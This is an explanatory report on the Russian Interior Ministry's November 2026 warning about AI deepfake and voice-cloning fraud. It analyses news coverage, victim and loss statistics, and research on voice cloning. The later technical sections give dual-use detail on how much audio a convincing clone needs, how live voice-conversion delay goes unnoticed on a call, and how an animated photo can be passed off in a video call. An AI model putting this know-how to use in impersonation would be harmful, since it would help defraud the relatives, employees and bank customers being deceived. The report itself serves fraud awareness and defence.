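# AI deepfakes and voice cloning in fraud: the Russian Interior Ministry's November 2026 warning and how to act on it

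## What the ministry said in November 2026

Impersonation fraud, the theft of money or data by someone who pretends to be a person the victim trusts, is much older than computers. Generative AI, software that learns from examples and then produces new text, pictures, sound or video, now lets fraudsters copy a real person's face or voice and present the copy to that person's family, staff or bank. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned the American public that these tools reduce the time and effort criminals spend on each target and correct the human errors that used to give a fraud away.

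Russia's Ministry of Internal Affairs, or Interior Ministry, runs the police, publishes crime statistics, investigates fraud and does much of the work of warning the public about it. On 15 November 2026 the Russian news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti reported on ministry materials about fraudsters' use of AI. Other outlets repeated the story through the day.

### The text and its retellings

The longest account is RIA Novosti's *В МВД рассказали о способах обмана граждан с помощью ИИ* (2026), and even that has only four paragraphs. Fraudsters, the agency wrote, use AI to make deepfakes, to imitate a person's voice and to substitute the video image. A direct quotation from the ministry adds the purposes: misleading people, posing as someone else and deceiving "trusted persons". (The Russian phrase can mean people who hold someone's power of attorney, or simply people close to them. The rest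 of the text fits the looser sense better.)

The ministry then said it saw a special danger in the use of these technologies "in attempts to bypass systems of identification and biometric authentication". Biometric authentication establishes who someone is by measuring a face, voice or other bodily trait. The ministry also warned that criminals can create images, videos and voice messages that imitate contact with a relative, a manager or a representative of an organisation. It said that a digital image or voice is not unconditional proof of identity, and advised anyone who receives an unusual request to check the other person through an independent channel, meaning one that the suspicious message did not supply. The ministry had in mind above all requests to transfer money, pass on codes or hand over confidential information.

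Two outlets retold the TASS dispatch and linked to it. *В МВД объяснили, как мошенники применяют ИИ для обмана граждан* (Popov, 2026) is a short item on Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site. The Pskov Information Agency's *В МВД рассказали, как мошенники используют ИИ для обмана россиян* (2026) is fuller. Both say that crimes involving AI are becoming one of the most topical areas, a remark missing from RIA's report. Neither includes RIA's list of relatives, managers and representatives. The advice is almost word for word the same, so TASS and RIA very probably worked from one ministry text and cut it differently. Neither retelling quotes the ministry directly, so a phrase found only in the retellings could be the ministry's own or an editor's.

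On most points the differences are trivial. On biometrics they are not.

| Outlet and time of publication | Drew on | Wording on biometric checks, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Popov, 06:02 | TASS | "to deceive systems of identity recognition and biometrics" |
| RIA Novosti, 06:25 | Ministry materials | "in attempts to bypass systems of identification and biometric authentication" |
| RT, 07:08 | RIA Novosti | "for bypassing systems of biometric authentication and identification" |
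| Pskov Information Agency, 22:59 | TASS | "in attempts to bypass systems of identification and biometric authentication" |

RIA and the Pskov agency, which followed TASS, have the same phrase, so the word "attempts" was almost certainly in the ministry's text. Within an hour, RT had dropped it in *В МВД рассказали, что мошенники используют ИИ для подделки голоса и видео* (2026), a rewrite of RIA's report. RT's version refers to using the technology for bypassing such systems, which a reader could easily take to mean the bypass works. RT also moved the adjective "biometric". In the original order it applies only to "authentication", and plain "identification" could include other procedures, such as a video call in which a bank clerk compares a customer's face with a passport.

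### What the terms mean

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A common example is a video advertisement in which a well-known actor appears to recommend an investment the actor has never heard of. Voice cloning means using AI to make new speech in a particular person's voice. For example, a mother might receive a voice message asking for money in her daughter's voice, though her daughter never said those words. The ministry's term "voice imitation" covers this. Video substitution means replacing the real camera picture with an altered or generated one, in a recording or during a live call. For example, an accountant on a video call might see the company's director while a stranger sits in front of the camera.

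These categories overlap. A cloned voice message is also a deepfake, of the audio kind, and so is a video call with a false face. The ministry's list therefore describes one family of tools from several sides, and nobody should read it as a count of separate crimes. (Over the summer ministry officials had divided deepfakes quite differently, into animated photographs, masks and avatars.)

Biometric identification finds out who someone is by comparing their face or voice with many stored records. For example, a metro turnstile picks out a passenger's face from everyone enrolled and charges the right account. Biometric authentication checks that someone is the person they claim to be by comparing their face or voice with that one person's stored record, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner's face. A fraudster trying to get into a particular customer's bank account usually faces authentication,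 and has to resemble that customer closely enough to match the stored record.

### Attempts and successes

A fraudster might animate a customer's photograph from social media and hold it up to the camera during a bank's face login. If the software rejects the picture, the fraudster has only made an attempt. If the software accepts it, the fraudster has bypassed the biometric check but may still need a code from a text message or run into a transfer limit, and no theft has taken place until the money is gone.

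The ministry's sentence would be true whether Russian banks had rejected every fake or let a third of them through. To support the stronger claim that fraudsters are defeating biometric logins in Russia, the ministry would have to name a system, or at least a type of system, and say how many attempts it recorded and how many succeeded. RIA's report and the retellings include none of these details. The November text also adds no evidence on the separate technical question of whether a fake can fool such systems.

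There are also no figures, victims, cases or named officials, and no title or date for the document. The ministry had such material available. Its officials had given figures for victims and losses in June. Less than two weeks before the notice, Moscow 24's *В Приангарье пенсионерку обманули на 26 млн руб с помощью цифрового двойника* (2026) described a pensioner in the Irkutsk region who handed over almost all her savings, 26 million roubles, to criminals using a digital double of the governor. The case illustrates the danger the ministry described, although the criminals deceived a person, not a login system.

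The advice also has a gap. The ministry singled out biometric checks as the special danger, but the reports contain no advice on stopping a stranger from presenting a relative's face to a bank's software. The ministry's remedy, ringing the relative back on a known number, protects against someone posing as the relative but not against this.

"Ministry materials" seems to be a standard attribution, not the name of a publication. Prime's *В МВД предупредили о распространенном виде мошенничества* (2026), an October item on false refunds for deliveries, uses it too. So does a TASS story about callers who pose as bank security staff or law enforcement officers and combine the calls with deepfakes, which Tretyak (2026) retold in *Психология плюс ИИ* on 20 October. Most likely the ministry sends news agencies short texts for publication, and they report them as materials they have seen. RIA had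 already run another ministry warning, on the theft of passport data, at 04:36 on 15 November.

### Who is speaking

TASS and RIA Novosti belong to the Russian state. RIA's founder is Rossiya Segodnya, a federal state enterprise. Vesti belongs to the state broadcasting company, the state funds RT, and the Pskov agency's founder is the regional government. A reader who saw the story in five places on 15 November was reading one ministry's statement in outlets that all depend on the state, so the repetition does not corroborate it. None of the versions quoted above includes an outside expert, a bank or a victim.

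RIA has closer ties to the ministry than a news agency usually has to a source. It filed its report under "Код из СМС" ("Code from a text message"), a special project against fraud. *В МВД предупредили россиян о распространенных схемах мошенничества* (Neshchimenko, 2026) says that the Interior and Foreign Ministries take part in the project. The project's declared targets are fraudsters and cybercriminals acting under the influence of handlers abroad. It describes schemes and offers advice, particularly for children and old people. The November report is best read as public-safety information, which explains its brevity and perhaps its lack of evidence.

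None of this makes the warning false. The police take victims' complaints and question suspects, so the ministry is well placed to know how fraudsters approach people. It has less direct knowledge of what happens at a login screen. A separate operator, the Centre of Biometric Technologies, runs the Unified Biometric System, the state's store of face and voice records that banks and public services use for matching. The Centre's press service had issued its own warning on 8 September that generative AI helps criminals write more convincing messages and fake voices, images and video, as RT's *Россиян предупредили, что ИИ помогает мошенникам подделывать голос и сообщения* (2026) reported.

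### What was new

Few of the warning's individual elements were new. Researchers connected with the ministry had been writing about the subject for at least two years. *Использование дипфейков как современный способ совершения преступлений* (Shepel, 2024), written at one of the ministry's universities, lists crimes committed by means of deepfakes. *Обеспечение защищенности биометрических персональных данных от использования в криминальных целях* (Zheludkov and Alekseeva, 2025), published in the same university's journal, discusses protecting biometric data from criminal use.

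The ministry's public warnings grew closer to the November text over time. In March 2025, its experts warned that fraudsters could use people's voice and face data to pose as bank clients and steal their money, as www1.ru's *The Ministry of Internal Affairs warns* (2025) reported from TASS. They advised people to end calls from unfamiliar numbers or, if that was impossible, to avoid saying "yes". That July, the ministry warned about video calls from deepfaked officials. www1.ru's *Scammers Impersonate Officials with Deepfakes, Calling Victims via Video Link* (2025) described these calls as an old scheme in a new digital form.

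In June 2026, Danil Filippov, deputy head of the ministry's investigative department, had already spoken of calls from apparent relatives and managers, whose orders people might simply carry out. Bobyleva's *МВД РФ*, citing RIA, reports these remarks and his view that the deepfake is the most dangerous technology fraudsters have. *В МВД назвали самую опасную технологию мошенников* (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, adds that the technology was not yet so widespread, though fraudsters would use it everywhere if it developed. That is compatible with the November remark about a "topical" area of crime, since a crime can be topical and still fairly rare.

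The ministry had also given this advice earlier in 2026. In July its press centre told TASS that people should end a suspicious conversation and call back themselves (Shevchenko, *МВД*, 2026). In September the ministry warned of generated videos of family members and managers (RIA Novosti, *В МВД рассказали, как мошенники используют ИИ*, 2026). Four days later it told people to listen for flaws, such as unusual silence in the background of a voice message or video call (Zvezda, *В МВД назвали признаки, по которым можно распознать дипфейки*, 2026). At the end of October it warned about generated celebrities in advertisements aimed at online shoppers (RIA Novosti, *МВД предупредило о схеме мошенников с использованием ИИ*, 2026).

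In November the ministry put the risk to identification and biometric authentication systems first among the dangers, whereas its March 2025 warning had referred more loosely to posing as a bank client. It also stated a general rule that a face or voice on a screen does not prove who someone is, and it did not ask people to spot flaws in the copy. Even this rule was not presented as new, since RIA wrote that the ministry "reminded" people of it. The Pskov agency, following TASS, reported that image and voice are "no longer" unconditional proof, which suggests a recent change, while RIA wrote only that they are not unconditional proof.

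Two weeks later, the ministry's press centre described to TASS a different scheme, which needs only an ordinary telephone. *В МВД объяснили схему добровольной передачи денег мошенникам* (Khudikova, 2026) sets out the stages. A stranger rings, claiming to be from a delivery service, a school or the military enlistment office, and talks the victim into reading out a code from a text message. The callers then frighten the victim by saying that criminals control their accounts, and someone posing as a law enforcement officer gets in touch.

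## Judging how common the fraud is

The ministry's June figures and those of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, together suggest that roughly 2–3% of the remote thefts and frauds known to the Russian police in early 2026 involved deepfakes, and that the victims lost a little over 2 billion roubles. Both estimates are rough because they rest on remarks that officials and bankers made at conferences and in interviews without explaining how the figures were compiled, and reporters garbled several of those remarks.

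### Four thousand victims and two totals

Danil Filippov of the ministry's investigative department told the St Petersburg International Legal Forum on 24 June that fraudsters had deceived 4,000 people with deepfakes in the first five months of 2026. Three reports of the speech include that number but differ in the detail they give on losses. Zvezda's *В МВД назвали самую опасную технологию мошенников* (2026) puts the damage at 21 billion roubles and the average sum at "up to 16 million". Bobyleva, relaying RIA, also gives 21 billion, as the total stolen from the victims. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, which worked from TASS, gives no loss figure.

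In an interview at the city's economic forum that month, Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, put the "average cheque" in deepfake cases at about 15–16 million roubles (Kunitsyna, 2026, *Кузнецов рассказал, сколько рублей приносят мошенникам дипфейки*). He also said at the forum that fraudsters had stolen at least 2 billion roubles with deepfakes since the start of the year, according to the online newspaper Vek's *Мошенники поставили дипфейки на поток* (2026). On 1 July the business daily Vedomosti, citing Sberbank data, gave a figure of "over 2 billion" for the first five months in *МВД России тестирует ИИ для выявления дипфейков* (2026).

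The two totals for the same five months differ by a factor of ten, and the average is hard to reconcile with either.

| Total loss in roubles | Average loss if there were 4,000 victims | Number of victims if the average loss was 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 500,000 | 125 |
| 21 billion | 5.25 million | about 1,300 |
| 64 billion | 16 million | 4,000 |

The simplest explanation for the 21 billion, though only a guess, is a lost decimal comma. Russians write 2.1 billion as "2,1 млрд", and that amount would fit both of Kuznetsov's phrases, "at least 2" and "over 2". If so, the comma could have been lost on Filippov's slide, in his speech or in RIA's copy. Zvezda's report includes several of Filippov's legislative proposals that Bobyleva's lacks, so Zvezda had a source besides her item, though it may still have taken the loss figure from RIA.

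Filippov may instead have given a total for all remote fraud, which reporters then attached to deepfakes, but this explanation fits the other figures less well. The Bank of Russia, the central bank, collects reports of fraudulent transfers from the country's banks. Its total for January to June 2026 is 14.75 billion roubles, so 21 billion in five months is too high. Police totals can be far larger because they can include cash that victims hand over in person. Vesti reported in a May headline that cybercriminals moved 300 billion roubles of stolen money through cryptocurrency in 2025. On that scale, 21 billion is much too low for five months of all remote fraud.

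The same headline is also a reason for caution about the lower figure. If the true total of stolen money runs to hundreds of billions, the Bank of Russia's data can't prove that deepfake losses were below 21 billion. The lower figure is still much more likely to be right, mostly because Kuznetsov gave it repeatedly and Vedomosti chose it a week after Filippov's speech, in an article about the ministry's own work on deepfakes.

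That leaves the average of 16 million. With a total of 2 billion it can describe at most 125 people, and then only if the other 3,875 lost nothing. Probably Kuznetsov was averaging over a small set of large cases, perhaps the ones his bank's security staff had investigated. The Irkutsk pensioner who gave 26 million roubles to a false governor would belong in such a set, and fewer than eighty losses like hers would account for the whole 2 billion. Zvezda's "up to" also makes the figure sound more like a maximum than an average. Either way, a reader who multiplies it by the number of victims gets 64 billion roubles, which is more than double the total that banks reported for every kind of fraud in 2025. (Kunitsyna's opening sentence goes wrong in the opposite direction. It gives 15–16 million as what deepfakes had earned fraudsters altogether.)

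The 2 billion figure is also weak because it hardly changed between June and September. Kuznetsov said "at least 2 billion" in early June. Prime's *Сбербанк оценил ущерб от кибермошенничества с использованием дипфейков* (2026) reported that on 3 September he told RIA that losses for 2026 had exceeded 2 billion. At the pace of the first five months, the total would have passed 3 billion by then. Either the fraud slowed sharply over the summer or, more likely, "over 2 billion" is a minimum that nobody had updated.

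### A 26-fold rise in what?

Kuznetsov's best-known figure is that the number of deepfakes in Russia has risen 26-fold since the start of 2025. He gave it to Vedomosti, which published it under the title *Количество дипфейков в России выросло в 26 раз с начала 2025 года* (2026), and he repeated it in September, again referring to the number of deepfakes. Other outlets applied the figure to different things. Prime reported in its opening sentence that the number of fraud cases had risen 26-fold. The radio station Govorit Moskva, in *В МВД сообщили о тестировании программ на основе нейросетей для выявления дипфейков* (2026), applied the figure to the volume of such material on the internet. Vek applied it to attacks and attributed it to the technical director of the software company Stakhanovets.

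A count of deepfakes doesn't measure how many frauds succeed or how many people are targeted. A fake video of an actor that nobody believes is a deepfake but not a successful fraud, and a gang can use one fake face on hundreds of people. Kuznetsov's own wording, the number of deepfakes, is the safest to use. Even so, without a starting value, the 26-fold rise could be from 10 to 260 or from 10,000 to 260,000.

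VisionLabs, a Russian developer of face recognition software, had identified about 900 unique deepfakes by September 2026, ten times as many as two and a half years earlier, according to Merkel's *Поймали в нейросети* (2026) in the newspaper Izvestia. That means multiplying by about 2.5 each year, while Sberbank's 26-fold rise in a year and a half means multiplying by almost 9 each year. Both could be true if the bank and the company count different material, but neither confirms the other.

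"Unique" presumably means that VisionLabs counts a video once, however often people repost it. Its total also isn't a count of frauds, since the recent cases that prompted the article involved fake videos of regional leaders. A company that looks for deepfakes in public will miss most of those used in fraud, because a live video call or a private voice message usually leaves nothing online to find, so the figures of 900 deepfakes and 4,000 victims don't contradict each other.

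### Rare fraud inside a falling total

Claims of 26-fold growth appeared in the same months as news that IT crime had fallen by almost a third. The ministry defines IT crime as any offence committed with information technology or against computer data. The figures below come from four reports: an interview with Filippov in *Маркировка контента ИИ и дипфейки* (2026), published by the legal news agency RAPSI; Popov's *За полгода в РФ зарегистрировано наименьшее с начала СВО число IT-преступлений* (2026); RIA Novosti's *В России две трети IT-преступлений в 2026 году составили мошенничества* (2026); and Vedomosti's *Число IT-преступлений в России сократилось почти на 32% за девять месяцев* (2026). Each change is relative to the same months of 2025.

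| Period in 2026 | All IT crimes | Change | Remote thefts and frauds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | no total given | −31.2% | no total given | frauds −26.5%, thefts −17.8% |
| January–June | 252,900 | −31.9% | 170,000 | −25.6% |
| January–August | 322,000 | −32% | 217,500 | about −27% |
| January–September | no total given | −31.5% | no total given | no figure given |

The overall fall in IT crime overstates the improvement in fraud. Online drug offences dropped by 62.2% in the first half, to 24,100, which accounts for about a third of the overall decline. Thefts and frauds still fell substantially, by a quarter. Filippov told RAPSI that the sums stolen fell by 24.1% in the first five months. Popov's headline calls the half-year total the lowest since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, which is slightly wrong because his own text gives a lower figure, 249,000,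 for the first half of 2022. The total is the lowest for any first half since then.

Deepfake fraud can rise steeply while fraud overall falls, as long as deepfakes account for a small share of the total. If deepfake cases had really risen 26-fold to 4,000 in five months, they would have started from about 150, an increase of fewer than 4,000. Registered thefts and frauds fell by more than 58,000 in the first half of the year.

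Police registered 170,000 thefts and frauds in six months, which is about 142,000 in five months if the cases were spread evenly. Four thousand is 2.8% of that number and 1.9% of all IT crimes.

The ministry seems to have given its own percentage. The local channel Piter.TV's *МВД предупредило о мошенничестве с дипфейками от имени родственников* (2026) reports that the victims were about 4% of registered crimes "of this type", which would make the whole type about 100,000 crimes. Piter.TV doesn't specify the type, which might be remote fraud without theft or only telephone fraud. By August, Vek was reporting this as 4% of all registered cybercrime, which can't be right, since 4% of the five-month total would be more than 8,000.

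All these percentages divide a number of people by a number of crimes. If a gang uses one fake governor to rob twenty pensioners, the result might be a single criminal case with twenty victims, or twenty registered crimes. A woman tricked by a fake "son" into transferring her savings, taking out a loan and handing cash to a courier is one victim, but her complaint may lead to several entries. The dates can differ too, because police register a crime when they open a case, which may be weeks after the loss. Some victims never complain. The true share might therefore be 1% or 5%. Deepfakes would be a factor in most Russian fraud only if the undercount were very large, and the people best placed to know do not claim that. Kuznetsov said in September that the deepfake share was still small, and Filippov had told the June forum much the same.

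### What the banks' figures add

The Bank of Russia's quarterly tables cover fraudulent transfers but have no separate figure for deepfakes. The category, called "authorised frauds" on the Bank of Russia's English pages, includes payments that victims made under deception and thefts by criminals who got into an account through a phishing link or malware. Banks reported 495,761 such transfers in the first quarter of 2026, worth 7.40 billion roubles, and 458,655 in the second, worth 7.35 billion. They recovered 5.7% of the money for customers in the first quarter and 7.0% in the second.

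In the second quarter, the average fraudulent transfer was about 14,200 roubles from a private person and just over 1 million from a company. A deepfake victim who lost 500,000 roubles lost about 35 times the average private transfer. Part of that gap arises because the victim's loss is a total for one person, who may have made many transfers. But the gap does fit Kuznetsov's remark that criminals usually keep deepfakes for targeted attacks where they might get a large sum.

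It also means that deepfakes probably account for a larger share of the stolen money than of the victims. The banks' total for five months would be around 12.3 billion roubles, and 2 billion is 16% of that. The real share is likely to be lower, because the banks' total leaves out some of the stolen money. Filippov told RAPSI that criminals were increasingly using couriers instead of middlemen's bank accounts, and banks may never report cash handed to a courier as a fraudulent transfer. Some of the 2 billion may be missing from the banks' total as well.

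The banks' figures also show how much a fraud count can depend on how easy it is to report fraud. In 2025 the number of fraudulent transfers rose by 31.2% but the amount stolen rose by only 6.4%, and the average transfer fell from 22,900 to 18,600 roubles, according to the Bank of Russia's *Review of Authorised Frauds*. From October that year, large banks had to include a button for reporting fraud in their apps. The central bank explains that many of the people who used it had lost small amounts and had never gone to a bank or the police before. Police statistics, according to Filippov, were already turning down in the second half of 2025. Official figures for that year could therefore be used to support a claim that fraud was rising or that it was falling.

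Counts of attacks are an even less precise measure of this fraud. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the number of detected "social engineering" attacks, in which criminals manipulate people into giving up money or codes, rose by almost half, from 19,151 to 28,678, while the amount stolen fell slightly. These attacks presumably include calls from deepfaked relatives, but also calls from any stranger claiming to be a policeman.

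### Who decides that a case was a deepfake

Filippov did not explain how the ministry arrived at 4,000, and Russian law gave investigators no obvious definition of a deepfake. In the same speech, and again to RAPSI, he argued that parliament should add the concept to the law on personal data. The half-year statistics, as TASS reported them, divide IT crimes by seriousness and type of offence, with no category for AI. So the number probably comes from a special search through case files or a survey of regional departments.

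In most such files the evidence would be the victim's own account. Someone tells an officer that the voice on the phone was her daughter's, or that she saw her director on the screen. Unless she recorded the call, a specialist has nothing to examine. Some of these victims will have heard a human impostor sobbing on a bad line, a method criminals used in the "relative in trouble" scheme long before voice cloning existed. Other victims will have spoken to a convincing fake without realising it, or will have reported the loss simply as telephone fraud. Some cases are therefore wrongly counted as deepfakes and others are missed, and the published figures don't show which error is more common.

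Databases that draw on news coverage have the same problem, because they can record a warning that criminals may use deepfakes as a case where they did. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Fraudulent Fundraising Scams in Russia* (2026) classes a set of Russian scams as an "AI Incident", meaning that harm had already happened. The stated reason, which was written by AI, is that a press article mentions deepfakes and financial fraud. The article listed is a Lenta.ru story whose headline announces a warning to Russians before a public holiday.

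Filippov and Kuznetsov also have reasons to care how large their numbers look, though this doesn't show that either man exaggerated. Filippov quoted his while asking for new laws on labelling AI content in a speech, but he also has an interest in good news because he credits the fall in IT crime to measures the state has already taken. Sberbank sees its own customers' losses directly, but Kuznetsov gave a figure for the whole country without explaining where the other banks' data came from. A high figure may suit Sberbank because it has its own detection software, and because a loss to new technology reflects less badly on a bank than a loss to a transfer it should have questioned.

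Banks' figures for prevented fraud call for more caution. According to the Bank of Russia's review, Russian banks reported stopping 13.9 trillion roubles of fraudulent transactions in 2025. That is more than 470 times the amount actually stolen, which was about 29 billion roubles, calculated from the refunds in the same review. Much of the prevented sum must consist of suspicious payments that would never have ended in theft, or of repeated attempts at the same payment.

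The most alarming claims have come from companies that sell AI tools. In May 2025 MTS AI, the AI subsidiary of a mobile operator, forecast that every second Russian would face a deepfake attack by the end of that year. www1.ru's *Disappointing Forecast* (2025) went further, with a headline that every second Russian would "fall victim" to one, which would be some 70 million people. The ministry's count for the following five months was 4,000. Even if police heard from only one victim in a hundred, the real number would be 400,000.

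MTS AI also surveyed businesses, together with the consulting firm B1, and found that 21% had already suffered deepfake attacks, the banking site bosfera.ru (2026) reported. The survey had 39 respondents, mostly heads of large firms, so the 21% is about eight companies.

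## How a voice or a face is copied

To copy a voice, a fraudster has to supply only a short recording and some new words. A developer has already done the hard part, which is training a model on thousands of hours of other people's voices so that it learns how human speech works in general. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) trained a Turkish system for telephone assistants on 18,195 hours of speech, 90% of which another speech model had generated. The training took about 210 hours of work for one high-end graphics processor. Criminals can imitate someone's daughter with the same kind of technology that a clinic's answering service uses to read out appointments.

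### From a recording to a new sentence

First, software converts the sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. Two recordings of the same person should produce more similar lists than recordings of different people. The description can be very compact. The system in *RSE-TTS* (2026) condenses a recording of any length into eight lists, along with another list of 192 numbers.

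Next, a speech model uses the new text and this description to generate a spectrogram, a map of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. *De-AntiFake* (2025) outlines this design. Changing only the description produces the same sentence in a different voice. A final component, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into playable audio.

Newer systems separate these stages less clearly. Saygili and colleagues' model generates compressed audio in 0.16-second pieces, basing each on the text and the audio so far, and a decoder then turns the pieces into sound. Some other systems treat the sample as the start of a recording that the model continues.

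A model can copy much of a voice from a few seconds of audio because it has already learned the general patterns of speech, and the sample only has to indicate which voice to use. But the model must fill in whatever the sample lacks. A recording of a daughter calmly discussing dinner, for example, contains very little information about how she sounds when she cries.

*Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) tested voice samples ranging from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Longer samples generally brought the copy's speed, emphasis and intonation closer to the speaker's own, up to about ten minutes. The copy's timbre, the basic colour of the voice, hardly changed. So half a minute of speech is probably enough to copy most of what a voice sounds like, but copying the person's way of talking takes a much longer sample.

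### Typing the words or speaking them

Speech made from text suits voice messages because the victim doesn't hear the preparation and the fraudster can discard bad attempts. In a live call, typing is the slowest step. Saygili and colleagues' system starts speaking after 0.032 seconds, but a person needs several seconds to type even a short answer. A chatbot could write the answers faster but would add its own delay.

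Live voice conversion software changes the timbre of the caller's voice as they speak but keeps their words, so the fraudster can interrupt, argue or answer an unexpected question. Much of the fraudster's own rhythm and accent often remains too. Because the fraudster still chooses the words, the software won't add details such as a private nickname a son has always used for his mother.

Voice conversion can't be instantaneous, because the software has to receive some speech before it can convert any. The system in *MeanVC* (2025) collects sound in 160-millisecond pieces. On a single core of a server processor, it needs 0.322 seconds of computing for each second of sound, or about 52 milliseconds per piece, so the total delay is about 212 milliseconds. *RT-VC* (2025) reports a delay of 61.4 milliseconds on a laptop-class chip: 32 for looking ahead at upcoming sound, 15 for collecting sound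 and 14.4 for computing.

Internet calls usually already have a delay, often a tenth of a second or more. Most people would not notice another 61 milliseconds, but an extra 212 milliseconds might make the pauses slightly awkward, as a weak connection does. So a caller who answers promptly and naturally may still be using a copied voice.

Faster conversion can reduce quality. *X-VC* (2026) uses a wider stretch of surrounding speech, which makes the joins between pieces more stable but takes more computing time than MeanVC. *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) reports that live systems struggle to keep the content intact, sound natural and adapt to voices absent from their training data. Still, the results are already respectable. Listeners gave the live system in *Zero-VC* (2026), which does not look ahead at all, an average similarity rating of 3.88, on what is normally a five-point scale.

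### How many seconds are enough

Within a month, Izvestia printed two versions of the popular claim that a few seconds of audio are enough to copy a voice. Merkel (2026), in *Количество дипфейков в России с 2024 года выросло в 10 раз*, says three seconds may be enough, and Tseiko (2026), in *Дипфейки для атак на бизнес подешевели в 100 раз*, says five. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats a second-hand claim of an "85% voice match" from three seconds. That percentage means little without the scoring method, and it isn't the chance of fooling someone who knows the speaker.

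Researchers usually measure likeness by asking listeners to rate it or by using speaker-matching software to compare the embeddings of the clone and a real recording. The usual score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. Different software produces different scores for the same voices, so scores are comparable only within one experiment.

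*RSE-TTS* took samples of increasing length from 30 speakers, generated the same four texts from each, and used software to compare the results with a separate real recording. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) asked listeners to rate clones made from samples of two to eight seconds.

| Length of sample | Software score in *RSE-TTS* | Listeners' rating in *MambaVoiceCloning* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | not tested | 3.87 |
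| 3 seconds | 0.378 | not tested |
| 4 seconds | not tested | 3.94 |
| 6 seconds | 0.448 | 4.02 |
| 8 seconds | not tested | 4.03 |
| 12 seconds | 0.518 | not tested |
| 24 seconds | 0.569 | not tested |

The listeners' ratings barely improve after six seconds, and the gap between two and six seconds is only 0.15, not much more than the margin of error of about 0.1 on each rating. The software scores, however, keep rising. Between 3 and 12 seconds, the copy became more like the speaker's voice for 28 of the 30 voices. The effect of length in *RSE-TTS* is probably larger than the table shows, because the list of 192 numbers always came from the full 24 seconds, even when the rest of the system received only three.

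Other experiments found different limits. Saygili and colleagues had the best results with 20–30 seconds. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity rose with sample length up to four seconds and then levelled off. It dropped sharply below two seconds, probably because the stage that produces the speaker description had too little audio to work with, according to the paper. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026) compared each speaker's longest and shortest available samples. The shorter samples lowered similarity in both systems tested, even though they were only two seconds shorter on average.

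*When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found no consistent benefit from longer samples, and some voices came out worse, which seems to contradict the other papers. But the researchers had made many of the samples by joining short clips or cutting up long recordings, and they suspected that the unnatural breaks had affected the results. They concluded that clean, continuous speech matters more than length alone, which is compatible with the other papers' findings.

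So the Izvestia figures are about right for how much is needed to make a recognisable copy, though a longer recording would still give the fraudster an advantage.

The Russian word for "yes", "да", lasts well under a second and contains one consonant and one vowel, so it gives a model little information about how the person pronounces anything else. None of these experiments tried a one-word sample, but the sharp drop below two seconds makes a convincing clone from one very unlikely. The ministry's 2025 advice to avoid saying "yes" therefore does little against cloning. Its advice to end the call helps more, because a minute of arguing with a stranger gives them plenty of speech to copy. Alla Khrapunova of the anti-fraud service Moshelovka told Zvezda that criminals may deliberately drag out a conversation to collect voice samples, even after the other person has seen through them.

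### How close the copy comes

In two large experiments, listeners judged whether two recordings came from the same person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers, using only the first two of each speaker's 32 recorded responses. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without telling them that some voices were artificial. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, cloned the voices of 100 American public figures from recordings that averaged about 12 seconds, and tested 1,290 listeners.

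| Pair of recordings | "Same person", median listener in Barrington and colleagues | "Same person", share of responses in Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two broadly similar speakers | 11% | 26% |

Both the clones and the real recordings scored much lower in the second study. Tang and Groh took their recordings from different interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice can vary a good deal. Barrington and colleagues' speakers all recorded themselves through one web application, probably in a single sitting, which would make two clips easier to match. It is therefore fairer to compare the studies by the drop from real recordings to clones, which is 17 percentage points in one and 10 in the other.

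Clones also vary in quality. Tang and Groh tested listeners on 400 pairs of voices, each made up of a speaker and that speaker's clone. For 26% of the pairs, most listeners said they heard different people. A fraudster can listen to a clone before using it and discard a bad one, so victims may hear better copies than the average in an experiment.

The 59% and 83% figures don't measure how often a fraud succeeds. All the speech was in English, and in Tang and Groh's study listeners correctly named the real speaker in only about a fifth of trials. A mother has known her son's voice for decades, which should help her, but she hears it over the phone, perhaps in a panic, and nobody has asked her to compare it with anything.

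A high similarity score from software overstates how convincing a cloned voice is to people. In *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), clones scored about as close to the speaker as a real recording did, and slightly closer when the system also used the sample as a guide to delivery. But Tang and Groh found that when a synthetic voice had a high score, listeners answered "same person" less often than would be expected for real recordings with the same score. They expect that a bank's voice check could accept clones that people would hear as somebody else.

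### Animated photographs, masks and avatars

In his June speech, Danil Filippov divided deepfakes into three kinds: the animated photograph, the deepfake mask and the deepfake avatar. The ministry's press centre repeated the list in July, as Shevchenko reported, but explained only the first kind. The other two names fit familiar techniques reasonably well, although the boundary between them is not sharp.

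One clear photograph may be enough to make a video of someone's face. A model takes movements from another source, such as a video of someone else or the sound of speech, and generates a series of images in which the photographed face makes those movements. Adding a cloned voice produces a short video message that seems to come from a relative or a governor. The video can't answer questions, but a fraudster can play it at the start of a video call and then blame the connection. The model has to invent what the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth and the far side of the head, so large turns tend to distort the face. The shoulders and background may also stay oddly still.

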